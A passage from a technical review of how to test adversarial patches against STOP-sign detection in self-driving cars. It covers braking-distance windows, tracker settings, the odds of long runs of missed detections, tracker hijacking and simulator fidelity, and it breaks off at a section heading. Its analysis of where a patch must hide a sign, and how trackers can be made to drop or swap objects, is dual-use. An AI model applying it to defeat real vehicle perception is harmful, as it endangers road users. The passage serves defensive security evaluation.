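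| Speed | Near end | YOLO v2 (reach 20 m) | YOLO v3 (reach 25 m) | YOLO v5 (reach 40 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16 m | 4 m | 9 m | 24 m |
| 30 mph | 22 m | none | 3 m | 18 m |
| 35 mph | 28 m | none | none | 12 m |

"None" means that the car cannot reliably stop for a clean sign, so there is no working behaviour for a patch to disrupt. The three combinations marked "none", YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, are the same three that Wang and colleagues left out of their later tests because the simulated car ran even clean signs. The match depends partly on the assumed delay, since with no delay YOLO v2 would keep 5 metres of critical range at 30 mph. Still, this simple calculation can help testers avoid uninformative combinations.

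The attacker's patch has to keep the sign hidden through most of the critical range, so the attack is much harder when that range is long.

### What the camera records on the way

The far end depends on how large the sign appears. In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a lens, light from the top and bottom of an object crosses at a single point and lands on the sensor behind it. This makes two similar triangles, one outside the camera and one inside. If L is the real size of the sign, D its distance, f the focal length and s the size of its image, then s ÷ f = L ÷ D, and so

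s = f·L ÷ D.

If f is in pixels, so is s. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres across appears 33 pixels across at 45 metres, 50 at 30 metres, 100 at 15 metres and 300 at 5 metres. A detector that needs at least 50 pixels can therefore find the sign from 30 metres away. Doubling the focal length doubles that distance but narrows the field of view. The distance also grows in proportion to the sign's width.

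The same formula gives the number of frames at each size. Suppose the car starts D₀ metres from the sign and drives at a constant speed v while its camera takes r frames a second. By the time the sign has grown to size s, the car has covered D₀ − f·L ÷ s metres, and

frames so far = (D₀ − f·L ÷ s) × r ÷ v.

The rate at which this total grows as s increases is

frames per pixel of size = r·f·L ÷ (v·s²).

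The number of frames at a given size is therefore inversely proportional to the square of that size. When the sign looks twice as large, the camera records a quarter as many frames per pixel of growth. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the example works out as follows.

| Sign's size in the picture | Distance | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 pixels | 30–15 m | 22 |
| 100–150 pixels | 15–10 m | 7 |
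| 150–200 pixels | 10–7.5 m | 4 |
| 200–250 pixels | 7.5–6 m | 2 |

Wang and colleagues, who published this derivation, also logged the sign's size over 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph, and the sizes closely followed the predicted curve. They point out that earlier attackers had trained their patches on sign sizes drawn evenly from a range. In the example above, sampling sizes evenly between 33 and 300 pixels would put three quarters of the training views at distances under 15 metres, but a car approaching from 45 to 5 metres records only a quarter of its frames there. A car braking from 30 mph at 6.0 m/s² also needs 15 metres to stop, so most of the training views would be at distances where a car that has not started to brake can no longer stop in time, even if it detects the sign.

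The frames are evenly spread over distance. Each 5-metre stretch contains about 9 frames at 25 mph, 7 at 30 mph and 6 at 35 mph, so a car gets only a few attempts to detect the sign in each stretch. On YOLO v3, for instance, the SIB attack left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 mph would therefore typically detect the sign in 6 or 7 of the 7 frames just before its last chance to brake.

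### Why gentle braking can make a weak attack matter

The near end moves outwards whenever the car cannot brake hard or its software limits braking. Tyres limit deceleration to the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s², so braking at 6.0 m/s² needs a coefficient of at least 0.61, while 3.4 m/s² needs only 0.35. If the road is so slippery that the car can brake at no more than 3.4 m/s², the braking distance from 30 mph is 26 metres, compared with 15 metres at 6.0 m/s². By TxDOT's formula for gradients, a 9% downhill slope increases the 26 metres to 36, and a 9% uphill slope reduces it to 21.

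Most printed patches work better from far away, where the detector is already less reliable. If the near end of the critical range moves outwards, the range no longer includes the distances where the patch fails. The car then depends on the distances where the patch works best, even though the patch itself has not changed.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the original FTE patch on YOLO v5 at 35 mph. The simulated car never crossed the line when it braked at 6.0 m/s², but it did in 20% to 50% of runs at 3.4 m/s², depending on the tracker's settings. The difference probably comes from how far away the detector could find the patched sign. From 35 mph, a car braking at 6.0 m/s² can start braking as late as about 20 metres away, and YOLO v5 still found the patched sign in 88.2% of frames between 20 and 25 metres. At 3.4 m/s², the car has to start braking at 36 metres, and YOLO v5 never found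 the patched sign beyond 35 metres.

This is good evidence that braking strength can decide the outcome, but weak evidence about how much the patch contributed. The published comparison includes no clean-sign runs at 3.4 m/s², and YOLO v5 detected even the clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres. With half a second of delay, the car would need 44 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 never detected even the clean sign at that distance. Some of the violations might therefore have happened without the patch. The formula also predicts more violations than the simulation produced, so the simulated car probably had more room, or slowed down faster, than these figures imply.

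The tester therefore has to calculate the near end from the hardest braking the software will use when it detects a sign late. If that is harder than its normal braking, a patch that delays detection a little causes an uncomfortable stop instead of a violation. If the software never exceeds its comfortable rate, that rate sets the near end.

### When the sign disappears after braking has begun

Misses close to the sign are harmless only if the car has not started to brake. As a car slows, its minimum braking distance shrinks, so the critical range extends closer to the sign.

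Suppose a car at 30 mph detects the sign early and begins to brake 30 metres from the line. It needs to decelerate at only 3.0 m/s² to stop in time. After 10 metres it has slowed to about 24 mph, with 20 metres left. If the software then loses the sign and releases the brakes for half a second, the car rolls another 5.5 metres and needs 4.1 m/s², which is firm but possible. If the gap lasts a full second, the car has 9 metres left and needs 6.6 m/s². This exceeds the 6.0 m/s² maximum assumed here, so the car crosses the line despite having detected the sign early.

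*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives similar figures for an example with a stationary car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more missed frames lead to a crash, according to a physical calculation.

*RACF* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a small-scale car. The software overlaid a patch on the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds, timed to the critical part of the braking, and only after the detector had found the sign steadily. Late braking counted as a failure even if the car eventually stopped. The timing makes this a test of interrupted braking, whereas a printed patch is on the sign from the moment it comes into view. The patch also had to cover at least 90% of the sign to count as a strong attack, which is close to simply covering the whole sign.

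### Two attacks with the same average

Consider two hypothetical patches, A and B, and a car travelling at 35 mph that can brake at 6.0 m/s². The detector finds a clean sign in every frame from 35 metres down to 5. Patch A hides the sign only from 20 metres down to 5, and patch B only from 35 metres down to 20. The car records about 38 frames, and each patch hides the sign in 19 of them, so both have an attack success rate of 50%.

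Ignoring the delay, the critical range is 20 to 35 metres. In that range, patch A succeeds in 0% of frames and patch B in 100%. With patch A, the car detects the sign 19 times in a row and has time to brake gently, although it must remember the sign once it disappears. With patch B, the car first detects the sign with just enough room to stop, so a half-second delay makes it stop about 8 metres past the line.

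Real results can differ almost as much. The RP2 attack on YOLO v2 has nearly the same overall average as a version of FTE that Wang and colleagues redesigned for YOLO v3.

| Share of frames in which the sign was missed | RP2 on YOLO v2 | Redesigned FTE on YOLO v3 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine distance ranges | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Critical range, as published | 33.1% | 65.6% |
| Critical range without 5–10 m | 44.6% | 82.0% |
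| Clean sign, same ranges as the row above | 48.7% | 27.0% |

The third row corrects the published averages, which start at 5 metres even though a car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 6.0 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. Leaving out the 5–10 metre range raises both figures and keeps the gap between them. In the last row, which matters more, RP2 again adds nothing to the misses of YOLO v2, while the redesigned patch triples those of YOLO v3. The two attacks targeted different detectors, so the patches alone may not explain the difference, but no one could have predicted it from the figures of 71.2% and 70.4%.

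The critical range also provides a quick check on published claims about distance. Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian carrying a patch from 20 metres down to zero, and explained that success at longer distances is unlikely to cause much danger. In their main result, the detector missed the person for more than 2 seconds, from 4 metres away until impact. A car that takes more than 2 seconds to cover 4 metres is travelling at less than 4.5 mph. At that speed it can stop in about 0.6 metres even with gentle braking, so the misses matter because detecting the person could have prevented the collision. At 30 mph the car would cover the same 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and could not stop in time even if it detected the person. The dangerous misses would then be those at the longer distances that the test set aside.

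### Counting only the errors that matter

Safety engineers had the same problem with ordinary detector errors, which are far too numerous to treat as equally serious. *The missing link* (2021) proposes performance measures that count only hazardous errors, such as certain misses within 20 metres of the vehicle, and ignore harmless ones. Kaul and colleagues go further and put a number on each miss. For a stationary object first detected at distance R, their method is the stopping formula turned round:

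deceleration needed = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v·t)).

At 30 mph, with a 0.3-second delay before braking, a car that first detects the sign at 30 metres must decelerate at 3.5 m/s² to stop at it. The required deceleration rises to 5.6 m/s² at 20 metres, 8.2 at 15 metres, and 15 at 10 metres, which is beyond any ordinary car. A tester can therefore express a patch's effect as extra braking. For example, a patch that delays the first usable detection from 30 to 20 metres raises the required deceleration by about 2 m/s².

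On two large sets of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. These errors occurred without an attack, but an attacker can aim for the distances that matter, so the noncritical share could be much smaller under attack. Kaul and colleagues also stress that such scores help select cases but do not replace closed-loop tests.

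*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) had already combined the two steps for an automatic emergency brake. The simulated car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Radar measured the distance over the last 30 metres, and beyond that the system relied on a camera and an image classifier to warn of the obstacle.

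The researchers first ran the model with a classifier that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. If the car avoided a collision in both cases, the classifier could not affect the result, and if it crashed in both, better vision would not have helped. The remaining combinations of speed and distance, at which the car was safe with the perfect classifier but crashed with the other, formed a "region of uncertainty". The researchers searched only this region for pictures that the real classifier got wrong, then reran the full simulation with those pictures.

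Even inside that region, only some misses caused a collision. The car crashed when it started at 25 mph from 40 metres, 27 mph from 45 metres and 31 mph from 56 metres. It stopped in time at 24 mph from 35 metres, 25 mph from 45 metres and 28 mph from 50 metres. As a control, the team moved the obstacle sideways in the 27 mph case so that the classifier recognised it, and the car then stopped with 9 metres to spare. Another miss, at 4.9 metres, had no effect because the car was already relying on radar.

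The stopping formula cannot explain this pattern. Even at 3.4 m/s², a car at 31 mph stops in 28 metres, which is within the radar's range, and one of the harmless cases began closer to the obstacle than any of the crashes. Something else in the model must have contributed, probably the controller's rules for moving from a warning to braking, so the software may need more distance than the physical minimum the formula gives.

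The radar does not provide the same protection for STOP signs, because radar cannot read a sign. A second model in the same work is closer to the STOP-sign case. In that model, a camera network alone triggered the brakes when it detected a cow on the road, and most of the misclassified pictures that the team tried resulted in a collision.

The method adapts easily to a STOP sign. The tester runs the simulated car with a perfect detector but hides the sign until the car is a chosen distance away, then repeats the run with shorter and shorter distances until the car crosses the stop line. The distance at which the car first fails to stop in time is the near end of its critical range, and it accounts for every delay and braking rule in the car's software.

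## Working out whether the tracker forgets the sign

A hiding attack succeeds only if the tracker's list of objects contains no STOP sign when the car reaches the near end of the critical range. A tester can work out much of this on paper from the detector's record of hits and misses and two of the tracker's settings.

### From boxes to tracks

Most driving systems use a design called tracking-by-detection. For each object the tracker stores a track, which records the object's position and size in the picture and how fast both are changing. It then repeats four steps with every new frame:

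1. Predict. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, moves each track's box to where it should be if the object has kept its speed.
2. Match. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the new detections, usually by how much they overlap, and picks the set of pairs that fits best overall. Some trackers also compare appearance. Each matched detection then corrects its track.
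3. Create. A detection that matches no track could be a false alarm, so the tracker starts a new track only after it has seen the object in H consecutive frames.
4. Delete. A track without a matching detection continues on prediction alone. After R consecutive frames without a match, the tracker deletes it.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, call H the hit count and R the reserved age. Suppose H is 4 and R is 6. If the detector finds a sign in frames 1 to 3 and misses it in frame 4, no track begins. If it then finds the sign in frames 5 to 8, the track begins at frame 8. Five misses in frames 9 to 13 do not end the track as long as the detector finds the sign again in frame 14, which resets the count of misses.

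### What the settings mean on the road

Wang and colleagues tested three pairs of settings. Two come from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.AI. The third follows a 2018 paper by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, who suggested setting H to 0.2 seconds' worth of frames and R to 2 seconds' worth. The table converts the settings into distances at 20 frames a second.

| Source of settings | H, R | Road covered during H frames, 35 mph | Road covered during R frames, 25 mph | Road covered during R frames, 35 mph |
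|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4, 6 | 3.1 m | 3.4 m | 4.7 m |
| Autoware.AI | 3, 5 | 2.3 m | 2.8 m | 3.9 m |
| Research paper | 4, 40 | 3.1 m | 22 m | 31 m |

With the research setting, a track made 45 metres from the sign lasts until the car is about 14 metres away at 35 mph, even if the detector misses the sign in every later frame. A car braking at 6.0 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop from that speed, so the track still exists at the last point where the car can brake in time. With Apollo's setting, the same track disappears at about 40 metres.

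These distances depend on the frame rate. At 10 frames a second, six misses last 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The tester should therefore report how many frames a second the detector processes, which may be fewer than the camera records.

A live track at the near end is also not quite enough, because the track has to last until the car stops. Stopping from 35 mph at 6.0 m/s² takes 2.6 seconds. If the detector last finds the sign just as braking begins, a track with a 2-second limit expires while the car is still moving at about 8 mph, a metre from the line. The detector has to find the sign again before then, unless the software keeps a sign in memory until the car has passed it, as some production cars appear to do.

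A track may also be in the wrong place well before it expires, because R limits only how long it lasts. In the earlier examples, the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the sign is 3 metres to the side. If the detector loses the sign at 40 metres with the car at 35 mph, a filter that assumes constant speed across the picture is only 7 pixels off after half a second, but 38 pixels off after one second, which is more than half the width of the sign in the picture. After two seconds the predicted box is more than 400 pixels from the real sign and no longer overlaps it, because objects speed up across the picture as the car gets closer. A new detection would then fail to match the old track, and the tracker would have to build a new one over H frames. A tracker that works in road coordinates avoids most of this error, since the sign doesn't move on the road.

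### Preventing a track and deleting one

An attack can leave the tracker without a sign in two ways. It can stop a track from forming by keeping the detector from finding the sign H times in a row, or it can delete an existing track by causing R misses in a row.

Preventing a track from forming can take far fewer misses than deleting an existing one. If H is 4 and the detector misses every fourth frame, no track forms, although the attack success rate is only 25%. If R is 6 and the detector finds the sign once in every six frames, the tracker never deletes an existing track, although the attack success rate is 83%. With R at 40, the corresponding rate is 97.5%. Real misses don't follow such regular patterns, but the examples show that the success rate alone doesn't determine what the tracker reports.

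With the research setting, the tracker often cannot delete the sign's track in time. At 35 mph, the last detection must be at least 51 metres from the sign for the track to be gone by 20 metres, and that is well beyond the range at which YOLO v5 detects even a clean sign. Wang and colleagues also note that this distance usually exceeds the detector's range. In such cases, the patch can work only by preventing the tracker from creating a track.

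In the SIB attack on YOLO v3 at 30 mph, the detector still had a 90.4% detection rate for the patched sign in the seven or so frames before the car's last chance to brake. If each frame is an independent trial, the chance of at least one run of four detections in those seven frames is about 86%, or 97% if three in a row are enough to form a track. The chance that the detector misses the sign in all of any given six frames is about one in 1.3 million. So the attack's only chance, if it had one, was to keep the track from forming in time. The detector found the clean sign in every frame of the same stretch, so that track was certain to form.

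### The chance of a long run of misses

If the detector misses the sign with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, then

probability that a given run of R frames are all misses = p^R.

| R | p = 70% | p = 90% | p = 98% | p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 90% | 87% |
| 6 | 12% | 53% | 89% | 89% |
| 40 | under 0.0001% | 1.5% | 45% | 98.3% |
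| 60 | under 0.0001% | 0.2% | 30% | 98.9% |

The formula covers one particular stretch of R frames, and a longer approach contains several places where a run could start. Over n frames, where n is at least R and no more than 2R, the chance of a run somewhere is

p^R × [1 + (n − R) × (1 − p)].

The first term in the brackets covers a run of misses that starts at the first frame. The second covers runs that start later, each of which must follow a detection. A car at 25 mph records about 62 frames between 45 and 10 metres from the sign, so with p at 98% and R at 40, including the later runs raises the chance of a long enough run from 45% to 64%. At 35 mph, the car records only about 32 frames between 45 and 20 metres, too few for a run of 40.

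Later papers often repeat a figure from Jia and colleagues, that an attack on the detector needs a success rate of over 98% to affect tracking. They used R = 60, the recommended setting at 30 frames a second. An attack that fools the detector in 59 of 60 frames has a success rate of 98.3%, but the one detection preserves the track. This is a counting argument about the worst case for the attacker. An attack with a 98.3% success rate may still fail to delete the track. If misses are independent, it would fool the detector in all of a given 60 frames only about 36% of the time.

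*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) both restate the requirement as at least 98% success over 60 consecutive frames. The second adds that no attack on a detector has reached it. Both use the figure to argue for attacking the tracker instead. But the figure assumes R = 60, ten times Apollo's value. With R = 6, a success rate of 89% gives an even chance of succeeding in all of any six consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues say that deployed systems usually use smaller values, and they also tested R = 5 with H = 2. The 98% figure also applies only to deleting an existing track, not to stopping one from forming.

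### Real misses come in clusters

The roadside measurements contradict the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. YOLO v5 missed the FTE sign in 96% of frames taken from 30 to 35 metres away, but in none taken from 5 to 15 metres. Viewing angle changes with distance, and light can change the attack's success rate for a whole drive. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so if the detector misses the sign in one, it will probably miss it in the next.

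Suppose a patch hides the sign in every frame on half of all drives, when the light suits it, and in 80% of frames on the other half. The average success rate is 90%, so the formula gives a 1.5% chance that the detector misses the sign in all of a given 40 frames. The true chance is about 50%, because the detector misses the sign in every frame on the half of drives with suitable light. For the same average p, any variation in p between drives makes the true chance higher than the formula's result, because p^R rises more steeply as p approaches 1.

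Clustering within a drive works in a similar way. In the next hypothetical example, the detector again misses 90% of frames on average, but after a miss it misses the next frame 98% of the time, and after a detection it detects the sign in the next frame 82% of the time.

| Chance that | Independent frames | Clustered frames |
|---|---|---|
| 40 given frames are all misses | 1.5% | 41% |
| 6 given frames are all misses | 53% | 81% |
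| 4 given frames are all detections | 0.01% | 5.5% |

Clustering makes long runs of misses much more likely, which helps the attacker delete a track. It also makes long runs of detections more likely, and by a larger factor, so it is harder for the attacker to prevent a track from forming. Which effect matters more depends on where on the road the clusters fall.

The RP2 sign on YOLO v2 shows that a long run of missed detections can be harmless. The detector missed practically every frame beyond 20 metres, and a car at 25 mph records about 44 frames there, so a run of 40 misses is almost certain. Treating the sign's 71.2% average miss rate as a constant probability would put the chance of missing all of 40 given frames at about one in 800,000. The run doesn't delete a track because none exists yet, and a clean sign produces the same run.

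Wang and colleagues' simulation accounts for clustering by distance because they gave each distance range its own detection rate. Within each range, they dropped detections at random, which makes neighbouring frames independent. This probably understates how often a real detector would miss the sign for many frames in a row, and how often it would detect the sign several times in a row.

A better test, which needs no simulator, is to film the approach at driving speed, record whether the detector finds the sign in each frame, and feed that sequence to the tracker in its original order. This gives the distance at which a track forms and, if the tracker deletes it, the distance at which that happens. The tester should repeat this with a clean sign and on different days, because even thousands of frames from one drive sample only that day's light. Zhao and colleagues' measure of the best success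 over n consecutive frames is also useful if n equals R. It reaches 100% only if the drive contains a run of missed detections long enough to delete a track, though the run must also come after a track has formed.

### When the attacker targets the tracker

Jia and colleagues showed that tracking can also make the attacker's task easier. Their attack, which they call tracker hijacking, makes the detector report a box slightly to one side of the real object. The tracker matches this false box to the existing track and calculates a false sideways speed from it. By the time the detector works normally again, the track has drifted too far to match the real object. The false track then survives for up to R frames, and the tracker takes H frames to create a new track for the real object. A large R, which protects a track against missed detections, therefore also prolongs the damage from a hijack.

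The researchers tested this on 20 clips of vehicles from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, using YOLO v3. They counted an attack as successful if the real vehicle no longer matched any existing track once the attack stopped. Hijacking took two to three consecutive frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the Kalman filter gave to new detections. An attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most about 25% of the time before R frames had passed. It succeeded when the vehicle's heading changed during the gap, so that the predicted position no longer lined up with the vehicle.

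All of this was digital, and Jia and colleagues did not run a driving test. With the recommended H, the real vehicle would be missing from the tracker for only 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels about 3 metres. They suggest this could cause a crash, but that would depend on the gap between the cars and how the planner handled the false track.

*ControlLoc* tests this with a physical attack. On recorded drives, the attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases across 16 combinations of detector and tracker, after 2.8 frames on average. Apollo's tracker was the most resistant, but the attack still succeeded against it in 96.9% of cases. With printed patches on a real car, the success rate was 77.5%, and the system behaved normally when it was not under attack. In simulation with Apollo's driving software, an average of 81.3% of attacks caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop.

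*ControlLoc* reports that its attack was about four times as effective as Jia and colleagues' 2020 attack, which suggests that the earlier attack's near-perfect result does not carry over well to other systems. The comparison comes from a competing team, but *ControlLoc* is still the stronger evidence that a few frames can be enough. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector but did not need to know the tracker.

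Neither team tested STOP signs. If a hijack lasted only a few frames, the detector could normally build a new track for the sign within 0.2 seconds, so the car would probably still stop. A vehicle is a better target because the planner reacts to where that vehicle seems to be going. An evaluation of a hiding patch on a sign can therefore treat hijacking as a separate attack, but trackers do not make cars safe from patches in general.

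Wang, Man and colleagues attacked the tracker without interfering with the detector. A person or vehicle moves near another one in a way that makes the tracker swap their identities. The attack always worked in simulation against SORT, a simple and widely used tracker, and worked up to 93% of the time against five others. Simple manoeuvres by people in the real world succeeded up to 45% of the time. A detector test would have recorded an attack success rate of zero, since every box was correct. The method can't be used on a fixed sign, because it depends on movement.

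### Tracking scores and newer trackers

Researchers often summarise tracking quality in a single score, which raises the same problem as an average miss rate. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked four trackers by altering the pixels of 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps in the CARLA simulator. They report HOTA, which combines how well the system detects objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLO v3 as the detector, and to 25–27% with YOLO v4.

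These drops came mainly from false boxes. Another score, MOTA, starts at 100% and loses points for every miss, false box and change of identity, relative to the number of real objects. Missing every object would only bring it to zero, but in the worst case it fell to −773%, which means there were almost nine errors for every real object. Many of the false boxes in a second version of the attack had labels such as "bird" or "chair", which driving software often filters out. The results show that attacking only the detector can ruin a tracker's output, but not whether a printed patch would make the tracker lose a STOP sign.

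Research on physical attacks against trackers still mostly concerns tracking people. *PapMOT* (2025) uses printed patches against pedestrian trackers and leaves driving to future work. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) examines trackers that carry objects forward in a learned memory, so the calculation with H and R does not apply to them directly. Simulated blur and noise lowered the identity-keeping score of even the more robust trackers by 8 to 9 points, and did more harm in crowded scenes. Such a tracker may have no fixed number of misses after which it drops the sign, so the tester has to replay the recorded approach and check the output.

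## Running STOP-sign attacks through a simulated vehicle

A recorded approach can show whether the tracker keeps a STOP sign, but only for a car that drives exactly as the filming car did. Once a car brakes, its camera takes more pictures per metre of road, and the recording no longer matches. A driving simulator solves this problem by computing what the sensors would record at each step. It passes the data to the driving software, applies the resulting steering, throttle and brake commands to a model of the car, and moves the car before the next step. In Shen and colleagues' PASS platform, detection, tracking and planning run 20 times a second and the controller runs 100 times.

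### Rendering the sign or injecting detections

A tester can bring a patch into a simulator by rendering or by detection injection. With rendering, the tester puts the patch on a virtual sign and runs the real detector on the simulated camera images. With detection injection, the tester films a printed sign with the patch on a real road, measures how often the detector misses it at each distance, and reproduces only those misses in the simulator. If the detector missed the sign in 60% of the frames in a given distance range, the simulator, which knows the sign's exact position, withholds that position from the driving software in a random 60% of frames in that range.

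Shen and colleagues rendered ShapeShifter and RP2 but injected SIB, which they had been unable to rebuild. Wang and colleagues injected everything.

| | Rendering | Detection injection |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the sign | Perfect digital copy | Real print |
| Light and camera | Simulated | Real, but only as on the day of filming |
| Distance and viewing angle | Follow the simulated car | Follow the filming camera, grouped by distance |
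| Order of the misses | Comes from the detector | Random within each distance range |
| Wrong labels, false or misplaced boxes | Included | Left out |

The main weakness of rendering is that a patch's effect can depend on colours and light, which differ between simulation and reality. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used the CARLA simulator to test patches meant to make end-to-end driving models stop for no reason. Against a model called TCP, only the patch optimised for the simulator's lighting stopped the car, and three repeats gave the same result.

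Shen and colleagues argue that a practical attack should be able to adapt to new environments, including a simulator. This seems too strict, because an attacker only needs the patch to work on a road. A patch that fails in the simulator may still work when printed, and one tuned to the simulator's lighting may fail outdoors.

Injection avoids this problem because the print, the light and the camera were all real. But it reduces the detector's behaviour to one number per distance range. Every detection that gets through is perfectly placed, so the tracker never has trouble matching it to a track. If the real detector had classified the sign as a person, as it did with one of the ShapeShifter signs, the simulated car would receive no detection. Random dropping also makes long runs of misses rarer than they are in real video. Because the rates are fixed in advance, changing the simulated weather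 has no effect, which is why Shen and colleagues did not vary light or weather for SIB.

Either method can also hide how long the software takes. If the simulator waits for the detector to finish before moving the car, a slow detector performs as well as a fast one. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured detection speeds on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. A single detector processed 66.9 frames a second, but a defence that ran ten detectors on every frame processed only 5.4. At that rate, a car at 30 mph moves 2.5 metres between frames, and four detections in a row take up about 10 metres of road. The tester should therefore run the simulated software at the speed it reaches on the vehicle's own computer.

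### How closely simulated detections match real ones

Shen and colleagues checked their rendering against real drives. They printed the ShapeShifter sign, fixed it over a portable STOP sign on a closed dead-end road, and drove towards it at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) with a phone behind the windscreen. They made 20 of these drives with the sign in different places, and one simulated drive on a similar road. They ran the detector on every frame and compared its confidence in the STOP sign over each real drive with its confidence over the simulated one. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80.

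They count any correlation above 0.5 as strong and conclude that the simulator is accurate enough for this purpose. The result is encouraging but doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together and ignores any constant difference between them. Suppose the real confidence over three frames is 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and the simulated confidence is 0.10 higher each time. The correlation is 1, but with this detector's threshold of 0.3, the real car misses the sign in the first frame and the simulated car detects it. Confidence also tends to rise for any sign as the car gets closer, which produces some correlation even if the simulator reproduces the patch's effect badly. Measuring the correlation for a clean sign would have shown how much of the 0.75 comes from the approach alone.

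The check covered one attack, one detector and one speed. It also compared only images, since no driving software controlled the real car.

Detection ranges give more reason for caution. In the PASS simulations at 30 mph, YOLO v2 missed the RP2 sign in 49.8% of frames within 20 metres and 45.8% within 30 metres. The miss rate is lower over the longer range, so the detector must have found the patched sign in more than half of the frames between 20 and 30 metres. In Wang and colleagues' roadside video, YOLO v2 never found even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. When they tested RP2 purely in simulation, one version of the patch left the sign detectable in 41.5% of frames between 20 and 25 metres.

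YOLO v2 therefore recognised signs from further away in the simulator than on the road. The simulated camera may have had a narrower view or a sharper image than the phone, or the simulated scene may have been easier. The difference is large enough to change a result. The PASS car plans to brake at 3.4 m/s² and needs 26 metres to stop from 30 mph. It always stopped for the RP2 sign in the simulator, but with the detection rates from the roadside video it could not have braked in time even for a clean sign.

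A better fidelity check would compare detection rates in the simulator with those on real video at each distance, for both a clean sign and a patched one. If the rates for the clean sign differ, the tester should adjust the simulated camera before testing any attack.

### Which simulators remain in use

Both main studies used LG's SVL simulator. LG suspended active development of it in January 2022, so testers can still run old copies but cannot expect fixes or support for newer driving software. Anyone repeating the studies will probably have to move them to another simulator and check the detection rates again.

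The more recent work uses CARLA. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing platform, built on CARLA 0.9.15, that can also send commands to physical vehicles. The platform includes ten physical attacks, but the paper's short description of it gives no STOP-sign results. Wu and colleagues used OpenCDA, which runs on top of CARLA. These recent uses are good evidence that CARLA is still usable, though a tester should check the latest release date before starting a long project.

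### Three attacks at 10 to 30 mph

In the PASS study, a simulated car drove along a straight city road towards a junction with a STOP sign. Shen and colleagues tested all 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day and three kinds of weather, running each combination ten times. They also tried three versions of the driving software, which differed in how they estimated the distance to the sign and whether they used a stored map to confirm it.

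RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter caused one in every 10 mph run on two of the three software versions. In those runs, the car did not stop at all. On the third version, the car stopped at 10 mph, presumably because it could get the sign from the map. No attack worked at 15 mph or above.

The table gives the detector's results at noon in sunny weather, for one software version. "Best 50" is the highest share of missed frames in any 50 consecutive frames.

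| Speed | ShapeShifter, missed within 20 m | ShapeShifter, best 50 | RP2, missed within 20 m | RP2, best 50 | SIB, missed within 20 m | SIB, best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 78.8% | 100% | 51.8% | 100% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 15 mph | 82.2% | 99.8% | 46.9% | 84.5% | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| 20 mph | 87.8% | 100% | 54.8% | 88.0% | 59.8% | 100% |
| 25 mph | 88.0% | 100% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 66.2% | 100% |
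| 30 mph | 88.7% | 98.0% | 49.8% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 100% |

The detector scores do not predict which runs ended in a violation. ShapeShifter had its lowest success rate within 20 metres at 10 mph, the only speed at which it caused a violation. The closed loop may explain this, because a car that brakes spends longer close to the sign, where this patch is most effective, and so records more missed frames there than a car that drives past. RP2 and SIB both hid the sign for 50 frames in a row at 10 mph, but the car still stopped. SIB's low scores at 15 mph have no obvious cause, since its misses came from the same published rates at every speed.

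Shen and colleagues attribute the 10 mph result to the tracker, which deletes a sign after 40 missed frames, or 2 seconds. A slow car records more frames on the same stretch of road. The planner also starts braking only when the car reaches its braking distance. To make the car drive past, the patch must therefore hide the sign for 2 seconds before that point.

| Speed | Braking starts at | Road covered in 40 frames | Last detection must be at least |
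|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m away |
| 15 mph | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m away |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 18 m | 30 m away |
| 25 mph | 18 m | 22 m | 41 m away |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 27 m | 53 m away |

ShapeShifter hid the sign almost perfectly within 10 metres but less reliably further out. That range is nearly enough for the attack to succeed at 10 mph but far from enough at 30 mph. With a tracker that, like Apollo's, drops an object after 6 frames without a detection, the sign would only have to disappear about 9 metres away at 15 mph, so the attack might have worked at that speed too.

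The study is narrower than it looks. The paper prints results for only nine of the 45 combinations: the five speeds at sunny noon and four changes of light or weather at 25 mph. The injected SIB runs did not vary light or weather. Shen and colleagues also remark that simulated results are generally quite stable, so ten runs of a rendered scene may be nearly identical.

### Five attacks at 25 to 35 mph

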